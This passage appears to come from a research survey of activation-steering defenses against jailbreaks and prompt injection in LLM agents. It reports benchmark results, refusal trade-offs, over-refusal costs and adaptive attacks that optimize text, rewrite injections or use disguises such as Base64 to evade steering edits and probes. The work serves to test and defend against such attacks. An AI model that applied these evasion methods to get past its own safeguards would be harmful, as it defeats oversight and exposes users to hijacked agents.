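| AlphaSteer | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6 / 86.7 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| CAST | 58.5 / 76.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Always-on | 87.1 / 28.4 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 95.6 / 66.8 |

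The clearest failure is always-on steering on Gemma, which lowered preservation from 98.8 to 28.4 percent. AdaSteer corrected slightly more harmful prompts and kept preservation at 86.7 percent. CAST's gate recovered 48 points of preservation but lost 29 points of correction. Even without a defense, the models refused 18 to 40 percent of the harmful prompts, so many of these failures disappear with a small change of wording. A defense should be credited only for what it adds to that baseline.

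The type of false positive also varies. AlphaSteer's losses on Llama came mostly from structural neighbors, which suggests that it reacted to the form of the question. CAST's losses on Gemma came more from word neighbors. A keyword-based test of false refusals would have caught CAST's losses but probably missed many of AlphaSteer's.

### Where MMLU and local tests disagree

Canesse and colleagues also ran MMLU on every combination. Each cell gives the change in the MMLU score, then the change in preservation, both in percentage points.

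| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | −10.20 / −4.0 | −2.50 / −23.3 | −10.29 / −3.4 | −4.88 / −4.4 |
| AdaSteer | −4.00 / −12.1 | −5.81 / −31.8 | −11.85 / −3.2 | −2.50 / −14.2 |
| CAST | −0.52 / −22.0 | −0.07 / −26.3 | −1.16 / −7.8 | −3.44 / −16.2 |
| Always-on | −17.20 / −70.4 | −6.20 / −49.3 | −21.62 / −36.0 | −20.81 / −31.8 |

MMLU and the preservation test can each miss damage that the other shows. On Llama, CAST lowered MMLU by only 0.07 points but preservation by 26.3, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have concluded that the defense did no damage. On Mistral, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer hardly affected the harmless neighbors but lowered MMLU by more than 10 points.

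The preservation scores are probably somewhat too high. Any answer that isn't a refusal counts as preserved, even if it is wrong or garbled, and the MMLU losses suggest that always-on steering damages answers. WildGuard also misses some refusals. It agreed with the majority of three human readers on 92.6 percent of 202 responses, but it missed 11 refusals and labeled only 4 other responses as refusals. Which model writes the neighbors matters less. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, the four methods kept the same order on average, though CAST's average preservation fell from 80.3 to 73.9 percent.

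Canesse and colleagues also tuned all four methods on separate prompts from the same families as the test prompts, including similar but harmless ones. A real deployment might not have such prompts. For always-on steering, they chose the strength that produced the most refusals without degrading the text too much. Weaker steering might have preserved considerably more of the model's ability.

Their results on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

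| Method on Llama-4-Scout | Correction | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| AdaSteer | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| CAST | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| Always-on | 62.5% | 94.5% |

Here always-on steering was one of the least damaging methods, while AlphaSteer, the least damaging on average across the smaller models, did the most damage. CAST's gate reduced correction by 18 points and barely improved preservation. PatchBench therefore shows that the trade-off depends on the model and the strength of the edit, not that an always-on edit is inherently worse than a gated one. Developers have to measure the trade-off on inputs similar to the attacks the defense is meant to stop.

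PatchBench covers only jailbreaks, and all four methods work by making the model refuse. An equivalent test for prompt injection would need different neighbors. For the email assistant, these could include a message that tells its human reader to send a report by Friday, or a to-do list the user has asked the assistant to carry out. The test would also have to check whether the assistant completed the user's task, since it can fail without refusing.

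### A worked example with a million tool results

The cost of false positives also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that a service processes a million tool results a day, each for a different task, and that 100 of them are poisoned. Its gate catches 95 percent of the poisoned results and wrongly fires on 1 percent of the clean ones. The edit spoils 5.6 percent of the clean tasks it touches. All these figures are assumptions, although 5.6 percent matches the benign utility that gpt-oss-20b lost with CounterSteer on AgentDojo. The day then goes like this:

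1. The gate fires on 95 of the 100 poisoned results and misses 5.
2. It also fires on 1 percent of the 999,900 clean results, which makes 9,999 needless edits.
3. Those needless edits spoil 5.6 percent of the tasks they touch, or about 560.
4. An edit applied to every result would miss no attack but would spoil about 56,000 tasks.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the gate's edits would be made in response to a real attack. The gate would still prevent about 55,400 spoiled tasks a day, but five attacks would reach an undefended model.

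Some of those five attacks would fail anyway, and some edited attacks would still succeed. Suppose that attacks succeed 47.5 percent of the time without the edit and 7.9 percent with it, as they did for gpt-oss-20b. Editing everything would then allow 7.9 successful attacks a day and the gated version 9.9. The constant edit would prevent two successful attacks a day at a cost of 55,400 spoiled tasks, or about 28,000 tasks per attack. In general, this break-even cost is

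$$k = \frac{(1-f)\,u\,N}{(1-r)\,(s_{\text{missed}} - s_{\text{repaired}})\,M}$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned results, $f$ is the false positive rate, $u$ is the share of touched tasks that the edit spoils, and $r$ is the share of attacks the gate catches. The two $s$ terms are the success rates of missed and edited attacks. Editing everything is preferable if one successful attack does more harm than $k$ spoiled tasks.

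| Change to the example | Tasks spoiled, gated | Tasks spoiled, constant edit | Attacks the gate misses | Break-even $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 56,000 | 5 | 28,000 |
| False positive rate of 20% | 11,200 | 56,000 | 5 | 22,600 |
| Gate catches only 50% | 560 | 56,000 | 50 | 2,800 |
| Edit spoils only 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 10,000 poisoned results | 554 | 55,400 | 500 | 280 |
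| The last three together | 10 | 990 | 5,000 | 0.5 |

For a summarizing assistant that is seldom attacked, the gate is clearly better, because only an extraordinarily harmful leak would outweigh 28,000 failed tasks. For an agent that makes payments and is often attacked, stopping one theft might justify spoiling 280 tasks. If the edit also does little damage and the gate is unreliable, a constant edit is better even when a successful attack does no more harm than a spoiled task. A higher false positive rate barely affects the choice between the two designs, but in the 20 percent case it multiplies the damage from the gated design by 20.

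The example probably overstates the damage of a constant edit. An AgentDojo task often involves several edited tool results, so the loss per result should be lower than 5.6 percent. The example also assumes that false alarms are equally likely everywhere, which PatchBench gives good reason to doubt. Suppose that 2 percent of the clean results closely resemble attacks and that the gate fires on a quarter of them. Those roughly 20,000 results would produce about 5,000 false alarms, compared with 9,800 from all the others. People who work in computer security, for example, could find the assistant unreliable while the overall false alarm rate stayed at 1.5 percent.

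### Steering that weakens refusals

An edit that doesn't harm performance on harmless tasks could still make the model easier to attack in some other way. Several 2026 studies looked for this effect in steering vectors that developers might use for ordinary purposes.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two such vectors from harmless data. One made models more willing to help, and the other made them write in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked, but they weakened refusals of harmful requests. The helpfulness vector cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2 percent to zero, but raised its harmful answers to plainly harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 percent. The JSON vector raised valid output on Llama-2-7B from 61 to 74 percent and harmful answers from zero to 11.5 percent. An automated jailbreak succeeded 77 percent of the time on the unsteered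 Llama-2, 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the helpfulness vector.

The vectors changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. A model that starts with an opening brace instead of an apology has already begun to answer. All three models in these tests are old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

A developer who tests direct harmful requests may not notice the problem. Goyal and Daumé III steered four models to stop refusing harmless but alarming questions, and they included refusals of harmful requests in the fitting data to preserve those refusals. The table shows percentages before and after steering with a difference-of-averages vector, the same basic kind that Russinovich uses.

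| Model | Alarming but harmless questions answered | Direct harmful requests handled safely | Jailbreaks handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Goyal and Daumé III tested a vector that encourages a model to answer harmless questions. It lowered resistance to jailbreaks on every model, and resistance also fell with each of the four other steering methods they tried. This probably happened because a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model. When they plotted activations from Qwen, the jailbroken requests lay close to the harmless ones, so the vector would encourage answers to both. The vector did not significantly change MMLU scores.

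They found a similar problem with steering that makes a model trust a supplied document over its own memory. The steered models followed correct documents better, but irrelevant or misleading ones also misled them more often. That side effect would be especially unwelcome in an agent that reads text from strangers.

Steering can also strengthen refusals by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. The trait's meaning predicted this effect poorly. The angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, predicted it much better. On five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85 percent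 of the variation in how vectors affected jailbreaks that dictate the opening of the answer, but it explained almost none on the smallest model, Qwen 3B. Vectors that pointed toward refusal made jailbreaks fail more often, but in the Qwen models tested on harmless requests, such a vector also increased false refusals.

### How far the audits apply to defensive edits

None of these vectors was a defense against hijacking, so the results apply only indirectly to defensive edits. Repairs for jailbreaks usually push the model toward refusal, which should make other jailbreaks harder and false refusals more common. The PatchBench results fit that expectation.

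Repairs for prompt injection could also make the model more obedient to malicious users. ARGUS, for instance, steers the model toward its user's instruction while it writes. This could protect honest users, but the steering direction may overlap with a general willingness to comply, in which case the model would obey malicious users more readily too. The audits make this overlap plausible but don't test for it.

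CounterSteer is less exposed because it leaves the model unchanged in conversations with no tool results, so it doesn't affect how the model responds to a jailbreak typed there. But if the user asks for something harmful after the agent has read a web page, the edited activations could affect whether the model refuses. AgentDojo can't show whether they do, because its users ask only for legitimate tasks.

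Comparing a repair's direction with the refusal direction takes little compute, but a small overlap doesn't prove that the repair is safe. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the effect on jailbreaks shrank by only 11 to 25 percent on average, depending on the model. Other directions evidently affect refusal too, and later layers may rebuild the removed component. Testing the steered model directly is more reliable, and Xiong and colleagues recommend doing so before release and again whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes.

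### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, try to keep a vector's intended effect while removing its effect on safety. Their method, constrained ablation, also has the acronym CAST but is unrelated to the gated method in PatchBench. It subtracts one component from the steering vector $v$ and then restores the vector's original length:

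$$\tilde v = v - (\hat r^\top v)\,\hat r, \qquad v^* = \|v\|\,\frac{\tilde v}{\|\tilde v\|}$$

An optimizer learns the direction $\hat r$ instead of using the standard refusal direction. It searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, under two constraints. The steering vector must keep nearly the same effect on the trait it was built to change, and the model must not refuse harmless requests more often than it does without steering.

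The table gives the success rate of harmful requests, averaged over three traits and seven conditions, including a direct request with no jailbreak.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

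Removing the learned direction brought all three models close to their unsteered level or below it, and it also helped against three kinds of attack not used in the optimization. The vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of their intended effect on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound unsafe, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

The constraint on false refusals is essential because optimizing only against attacks will readily produce a model that refuses nearly everything. In a test on Llama, removing this constraint lowered attack success by only another 1.4 points but raised false refusals from 1.8 points below the unsteered level to 13.2 points above. Removing both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points.

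The method does not restore general ability. Steering toward the three traits lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and steering with the corrected vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. Each vector also seems to need its own correction. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector, jailbreaks succeeded 4.7 points more often than without steering, compared with 10.6 points more often for the original vector. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

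A defender could adapt this method to a repair by requiring that the corrected vector still stop injections, though Li and Kasneci did not test that. Learning each correction took 90 to 120 minutes on one graphics processor. Their method corrects a vector at only one layer, so a repair that uses a different vector at each of several layers, such as CounterSteer, would need a more elaborate version.

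## Testing the defense against attackers who know it

AgentDojo's attacks were written without CounterSteer in mind. A fixed set like this measures how often attacks succeed on average, but an attacker needs only one success. Suppose each new wording of an attack has an independent 3 percent chance of getting past a defense. An attacker who tries 50 wordings then has a probability of $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or about 78 percent, of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure should do better.

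In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of twelve published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Circuit breakers and consistency training, which don't edit the model at run time, also did much worse against stronger attackers than against fixed attacks.

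### Four levels of knowledge

In Russinovich's threat model, the attacker may know everything about CounterSteer, including the vector. He tested four kinds of attacker, each using more of that knowledge than the last. The table gives the results on gpt-oss-20b, and the dash marks a test he did not run.

| What the attacker uses | Cases | Succeeded, undefended | Succeeded, CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
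| Old attacks that beat other defenses | 2,052 | 128 | 0 |
| Repeated queries, for tool hijacks | 18 | – | 3 |
| Repeated queries, for argument hijacks | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| A rebuilt copy of the defense | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| The exact vector and dose | 52 | 22 | 2 |

### Replayed attacks

The old attacks come from the LLMail-Inject challenge, whose participants submitted 461,640 attacks against email assistants with various defenses. Russinovich took the 2,018 distinct texts that had fully succeeded. Some had beaten more than one level of the challenge, so they made up 2,052 cases. None of these cases succeeded on gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer. In a replay of 1,537 cases on Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer reduced successes from 117 to zero.

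None of the 2,052 attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded with CounterSteer, but 94 percent of them also failed without it. Participants had written them for other models, and such attacks transfer poorly. When a team in the original challenge sent the same text to both target models under the same defense, an attack that beat one model beat the other only 14.3 percent of the time. Only the 128 attacks that worked on the undefended model therefore test whether CounterSteer stops attacks, and zero successes in 128 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent.

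Those 128 attacks are also rather alike. On both models, over 90 percent of the attacks that succeeded without the defense used text that imitated the format of a trusted message or tool call. CounterSteer's direction is meant to suppress the confusion such text causes, so the replay is good evidence that the defense works on its intended target but weak evidence about other attacks.

### Repeated queries

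The next attacker sees what the defended model does and can try again. Russinovich gave this attacker 24 wordings of the instruction for each case, varying in voice and in how much authority they claimed. A case counts as broken if any of the 24 works.

Three of 432 tool hijack attempts, or 0.7 percent, succeeded against CounterSteer. Each success was in a different case, so the attacker broke 3 of 18 cases, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 6 to 39 percent.

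CounterSteer did much worse on argument hijacks. The edit can miss these because the attacker's value reaches the final call through the model's reasoning. The table compares four defenses with the undefended model on the same 18 cases.

| Defense | Cases broken | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
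| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of individual attempts, but this gives little protection against an attacker who can make 24 of them. If the attempts were independent, a 30.3 percent success rate would mean at least one success in practically every case. In five cases every attempt failed, so some requests evidently don't succeed under any of the wordings tested. What makes these requests different is unknown.

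The search broke SecAlign, which fine-tunes the weights, in only one case. That case was arguably a scoring error, because the model quoted the injected text in an email the user had asked for. However, the search used the same kinds of wording that Russinovich had used to train SecAlign and to fit CounterSteer's direction. An attacker who invented new kinds might do better against both.

These figures count any case in which the model performed the injected action. On the stricter measure, which requires the attacker's exact payload, 1 of 18 argument hijacks succeeded against CounterSteer, but only 3 of 18 succeeded against the undefended model.

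Adaptive tests can also mislead a developer who uses them to choose between designs. Russinovich rejected an alternative configuration after held-out testing, although it had looked better in this search. Counting both kinds of hijack, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 18 cases against the alternative, compared with 15 against the deployed version.

### Rewriting attacks with AutoDojo

The 24 wordings were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not use one failure to improve the next attempt. *AutoDojo* (2026) instead uses a language model to rewrite each injection in response to what the running agent did, and uses AgentDojo's checker to determine whether the attack worked.

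A defense can look much stronger or weaker depending on the attack used to test it. The paper compares AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs against the target. With no defense, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for the best earlier attack. Against DataFilter, a defense that sanitizes retrieved text, the figures were 33.4 and 5.7 percent. A developer who tested DataFilter only with the earlier attacks would have thought it several times safer than it was.

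Russinovich ran AutoDojo for six rounds of rewriting on 36 combinations of environment, attacker goal and injection point. The table gives the average success rate of the attacker's best attempt. A dash means he reports no result.

| Defense | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 73.0% | 37.7% |
| CounterSteer | 17.5% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| AGRI | 14.3% | 41.1% | – |
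| SecAlign | 16.0% | – | – |
| PIGuard | 16.6% | 36.0% | – |
| DeBERTa filter | 14.6% | – | – |
| CachePrune | 30.5% | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Reminder | 47.3% | – | – |
| Sandwich | 48.9% | – | – |
| PromptGuard-2 | 52.7% | 67.0% | 36.9% |
| Spotlighting | 58.5% | – | – |

On the first two models, CounterSteer cut the attacker's success rate to about a quarter of what it was without a defense. On gpt-oss-20b, four other defenses did about as well, and the differences among the five are too small to rank them from 36 combinations. But two of those four are the filters that disrupt roughly half of legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, PIGuard let through 1.1 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for CounterSteer, but that lead disappeared under AutoDojo.

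Most of the attacks that beat CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b were in the banking environment, where 45.8 percent succeeded, compared with 85.0 percent without a defense. SecAlign did no better there, at 47 percent. Users in these tasks ask the agent to pay what a document lists, so an attacker can plant false data without giving any instruction. CounterSteer's overall rate of 17.5 percent weights the three environments equally, which implies that it cut attack success in the other two, Slack and travel, from about 58 to 3 percent. The overall rate therefore combines good protection against injected instructions with poor protection when the user has told the agent to act on a document's contents.

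The attacker gained little from rewriting. The four starting attacks reached 14.7 percent against CounterSteer, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 points, compared with about 7 points against each of its two strongest rivals. This suggests that the remaining weakness doesn't depend much on optimization, at least over a short search. Russinovich did not run AutoDojo beyond six rounds, whereas He and colleagues gave their attacker 200 attempts per case when they tested AttriGuard. *AutoDojo* also predicts that results will improve with a more capable rewriting model, so the 2026 figures could soon understate what an attacker can do.

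### Rebuilding the defense and using the exact vector

An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients, which show how small changes to a text would affect the model's output. Gradients from an undefended model are of limited use if CounterSteer changes how the model responds. Russinovich therefore tested an attacker who builds a private copy of the defense from his published recipe and optimizes attacks against the copy.

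The copy closely matched the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.974 between their directions at each layer. None of the 12 attacks optimized against the copy worked on either the copy or the deployed defense, while five of the same 12 worked with no defense. The true success rate against the defense could still be as high as 24 percent. Russinovich had planned 16 cases, but four did not finish.

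His recipe always selects the same fitting records, which helps the attacker build a close copy. When he added 12 records to the original 24, the cosine fell to between 0.88 and 0.91. He did not test attacks optimized against that less faithful copy.

The last attacker has the deployed vector and dose and computes gradients through the defended model. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 tool-hijack cases (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 13 percent), so the defense doesn't seem to depend heavily on keeping the vector secret, though the attack may be weak. On the undefended model, its optimized texts succeeded in 22 of 52 cases, while the plain injections they started from succeeded in 26.

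The results for argument hijacks are even less informative. With the exact vector, the attacker broke only 1 of 52 cases, and the plain injection had already broken that one. Russinovich doesn't count this as robustness, because the attack was optimized to make the model issue the hijacked call immediately, whereas the model had reasoned first in all 306 successful argument hijacks he examined. A revised version of the attack mostly failed to converge. On Qwen3-30B, the exact-vector attack broke none of 16 cases, but many of the searches were still improving when they ran out of steps.

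Attackers who knew more about the defense did not succeed more often. The attacker who could only watch the model's output broke most of the argument-hijack cases, using a query search that reworded the whole instruction. The attacker with the exact vector broke almost none, using a gradient attack that could only add a short string to an existing injection. Russinovich did not test a wording search guided by the exact vector, which would combine the advantages of both.

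He did test an attack on the arithmetic of the edit. CounterSteer subtracts a fixed amount and restores the activation's length, so the same subtraction turns a longer activation by a smaller angle. If an attacker could make every activation $\kappa$ times as long, the effective dose would be

$$\alpha_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\alpha}{\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 1.25$, the dose falls by a fifth, which was enough to restore most argument hijacks in Russinovich's earlier tests. But across 14 ways of altering the text, the largest increase at the tokens carrying the instruction was 0.6 percent, and attack success did not change. The formula has this weakness, but it seems hard to exploit through text, at least on gpt-oss-20b. Text written to have a small component along the steering direction is a more obvious threat, and Russinovich lists it among the attacks he has not measured.

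An attack might also work through the model's own writing, which CounterSteer never edits directly. In 24 cases, the undefended model quoted the injected instruction in its reasoning 7 times, and the defended model never did. Only three of the undefended runs went on to adopt the attacker's value, so the test was too small to show whether CounterSteer blocks such attacks.

All these tests used automated searches or old attacks, not people attacking CounterSteer directly. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air had no adaptive tests, so their low attack success rates on AgentDojo may not hold against an attacker who adjusts to the defense.

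### A fixed direction that failed on Llama

Yu and colleagues tested their own steering edit against adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found no protection. The attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time without the edit and 27.4 percent with it. On ordinary Slack attacks, a direction fitted to the same model had cut the success rate from 32.5 to 19.5 percent. Yu and colleagues don't describe how the adaptive attacks worked or how many cases they ran, so the 1.1-point increase may be noise.

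Their tests of disguised attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B give some idea of how a fixed direction can fail. The disguises were fixed in advance, so the attacks were not adaptive. The second column gives the distance between attacked and harmless activations along the steering direction, in standard deviations. The last column uses a new direction fitted to disguised examples.

| Attack | Separation | Success, no edit | Success, original direction | Success, refitted direction |
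|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 | 85.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Paraphrased | 2.41 | 82.4% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
| Letters replaced with digits | 1.25 | 62.1% | 48.5% | 22.4% |
| Spread over several steps | 1.05 | 55.4% | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Base64 encoding | 0.99 | 45.2% | 39.1% | 25.1% |
| Concealed meaning | 0.82 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 34.2% |

The original direction works well against paraphrases but has little effect on the stronger disguises, whose activations lie closer to those of harmless text along that direction. Results improve after refitting, so the model still encodes useful information about these attacks, but along a different direction. A defender can refit after seeing a new disguise, though the attacker can then look for another.

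CounterSteer also uses a fixed direction, and it held up much better on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Several differences might explain the contrast:

- **Span.** CounterSteer edits every token of each tool result, while Yu and colleagues' main edits change a single token. An attack might move the decisive signal to tokens that a narrow edit misses. On fixed attacks, however, widening their layer-20 edit on Qwen from one token to the whole tool result only lowered attack success from 31.3 to 28.1 percent.
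- **Layers.** CounterSteer edits three layers, so an attack that restores the signal after the first edit still has to get past two more. Yu and colleagues usually edit one.
- **Rule for acting.** Their edit does nothing when the coordinate is at or below the harmless average. CounterSteer subtracts its fixed amount in either case, so an attacker gains less by making an injection look normal along the direction.
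- **Model.** CounterSteer was also weak on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered AutoDojo's success only from 37.7 to 30.7 percent. Russinovich considers the undefended rate on this model too low to separate defenses reliably.
- **Attack.** The two groups used different attacks, and the unknown strength of Yu and colleagues' attack makes it impossible to tell how much this matters.

The model seems to be an important part of the explanation. CounterSteer removed about 74 percent of successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b but only 19 percent on Llama, even though it edited whole tool results at three layers in both models. No study has isolated the effect of any of these differences. A direct test would run both edits on Llama against the same AutoDojo attacks, then change the span, the layers and the rule one at a time.

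### Two ways past a gate

An attacker can beat a gated defense by evading the gate or by using an attack that still works after the repair. The second seems to be AGRI's main weakness. On gpt-oss-20b, AGRI did as well as any defense under AutoDojo, but on Qwen3-30B it let through 41.1 percent of AutoDojo's attacks, compared with 10.0 percent of AgentDojo's fixed ones. Three of the 36 Qwen combinations gave no valid adaptive result, so the true AutoDojo figure could be as high as 49.5 percent. The model often didn't follow the protective passage. CounterSteer let through 18.8 percent of AutoDojo's attacks on that model, perhaps because its edit doesn't depend on the model following advice.

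Dong and colleagues also found that AGRI's probe keeps working when attacks change. They had a language model rewrite injections until they hijacked the agent, then tested the probes on the results without retraining them. The probes scored AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But the search selected attacks for hijacking the model, not for evading the probe. A second attack targeted the model's internal signal and lowered the Gemma score to 0.956, which is still high, but it used one fixed addition to the text, with no optimization. Neither test shows how well the probe would detect attacks from someone who can see its score and search for text that lowers it.

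Wen and colleagues tested their own detector, a classifier that reads layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, against an attacker who knows the defense. On fixed attacks, the detector caught every example of five kinds of disguise, including replaced letters and Base64, whereas a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3 percent of attacks with replaced letters. They then optimized a string to lower the layer-24 score while still making the model follow the attack. With the threshold set to allow 5 percent false positives, recall (the share of attacks the detector catches) fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

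A fall of that size can remove much of a gate's benefit. In the earlier example, attacks succeeded 50 percent of the time when the gate missed them and 10 percent when it caught them. With perfect recall, 10 percent of attacks would succeed, compared with about 31 percent at a recall of 0.48. Improving the repair would hardly help, because most of the successful attacks would never have triggered it.

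A separate detector that uses only the text had lower recall to begin with, but the optimized string reduced it only from 0.625 to 0.600. Using both detectors would therefore catch at least 60 percent of these attacks, but with more false positives. An attacker who knew about both could optimize against both, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

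## Reusing a repair on new attacks, channels and models

A steering vector used as a repair usually still works when attackers reword their instructions, and it keeps part of its effect on new families of attack. It can fail when the agent reads text from a new source, such as a new kind of document. If the operator changes the model, the new one generally needs its own vector, layers and steering strength, although the method for finding them can stay the same.

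### New wordings

Russinovich ran the strictest test of new wording on Gemma-4-31B. He had not used any of the test's 30 web pages, its four wordings for each type of hijack or its ways of claiming authority to fit or tune the defense. With CounterSteer, 2 of 52 argument hijacks (3.8 percent) and no tool hijacks succeeded. Without it, 96.2 percent of argument hijacks and 86.5 percent of tool hijacks did. An earlier test of CounterSteer on familiar pages and wordings gave the same success rates for both types of hijack, so the new material did not measurably weaken the defense.

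However, both attacks that survived used the same new wording, which succeeded in 2 of 13 cases. The other three wordings failed in all of their combined 39 cases. An attacker who found the successful wording could keep using it, so an average over several wordings makes the defense look somewhat safer than it is.

The tests on other models were less strict. Of the 52 argument hijacks in web pages, 12 differ from a development template only in capitalization or a single space. Leaving them out raises the attack success rate on Qwen3-30B only slightly, from 17.3 to 20.0 percent. Russinovich also refitted the gpt-oss-20b vector without examples from one level of claimed authority. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the deployed vector, so the vector does more than detect familiar phrases.

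Rewording an attack weakens a repair more when the new text no longer resembles a command. The fixed direction that Yu and colleagues tested worked less well against attacks disguised by methods such as Base64 encoding, and attacks worded as bland corrections to a tool argument often still work against CounterSteer.

### New families of attack

Yu and colleagues tested transfer to new families of attack by fitting a direction on three families and testing it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen-2.5-7B in two AgentDojo environments. The direction in the last row was computed with a slightly different method, which gave attack success rates of 21.8 and 20.2 percent when fitted and tested in the same environment.

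| Source of the direction | Slack attacks | Workspace attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| Same environment, all four families | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| Same environment, tested family left out | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| The other environment | 32.2% | 30.5% |

On Slack, the full direction lowered attack success by 13.4 points, and the direction computed without examples from the tested family lowered it by 10.0 points, or 75 percent as much. On Workspace, it was 70 percent as effective. Most of what the direction captures is therefore common to the four families, though even the full direction had only a modest effect.

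Adding a new family may not take much data. With 32 training runs instead of 240, the Slack direction still lowered attack success by 9.8 points. With only eight, it lowered attack success by 2.1 points and benign utility by 5.2, so refitting on so few runs could do more harm than good.

Wen and colleagues found stronger transfer in their customer-service setting. They averaged activations from runs that had resisted blunt attacks, then patched this average into runs that had obeyed disguised attacks, such as instructions hidden in a role-play or split across sentences. Patching at layer 30 of Qwen3-4B made 96.5 percent of these runs resist. An average from harmless questions did so in 42.1 percent of runs, and a random vector in none.

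In the first layers, activations differed eight to nine times as much between disguised and blunt attacks as between obeying and resisting. The success of the patch at layer 30 suggests that the two kinds of attack depend on similar signals in later layers. If so, that would be a reason to prefer late layers for a repair that has to cover unfamiliar attacks. But transfer is easier in this setting because the same polite refusal is a suitable response to every attack.

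### New sources of untrusted text

The last row of the table shows much weaker transfer between environments. The Slack direction barely affected Workspace attacks, and the Workspace direction did little against Slack attacks. Both environments belong to the same benchmark, and the agent reads both through tool results, so even a technically small change of source can make a vector ineffective.

Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of source and also found that a direction fitted on one did little to stop attacks in another. A direction fitted on synthetic tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in such outputs from 85.2 to 15.4 percent, but left the rates for attacks in Slack and in the agent's stored memory nearly unchanged. A direction fitted on memory cut the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4 to 18.5 percent, but had little effect on attacks in tool outputs.

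This is surprising because a probe can tell instructions from data across sources. At layer 20, it did so with an AUROC of 0.972 on 120 examples from three sources. When Yu and colleagues removed the directions that identified the source, the score fell only to 0.958.

A toy example shows how a probe can read a role in every channel while an edit works in only one. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is high for any instruction, the second makes the model act on instructions in tool outputs, and the third makes it act on instructions in memory. A tool-output instruction is (1, 3, 0), a memory instruction is (1, 0, 3), and harmless data is (0, 0, 0). A probe that reads the first number detects both instructions.

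The direction fitted on tool outputs is $d = (1, 3, 0)/\sqrt{10}$. Removing the projection on it turns the tool-output instruction into (0, 0, 0), but turns the memory instruction into (0.9, −0.3, 3). The third coordinate, which makes the model act on memory, is still 3. Increasing the dose wouldn't change it, because the third coordinate of $d$ is 0.

Real activations may not be organized this way, and Yu and colleagues did not identify the components responsible. Their edit also applies only when an activation's value along the tool-output direction is above the benign average, so it might never apply to memory attacks if their values along that direction are low.

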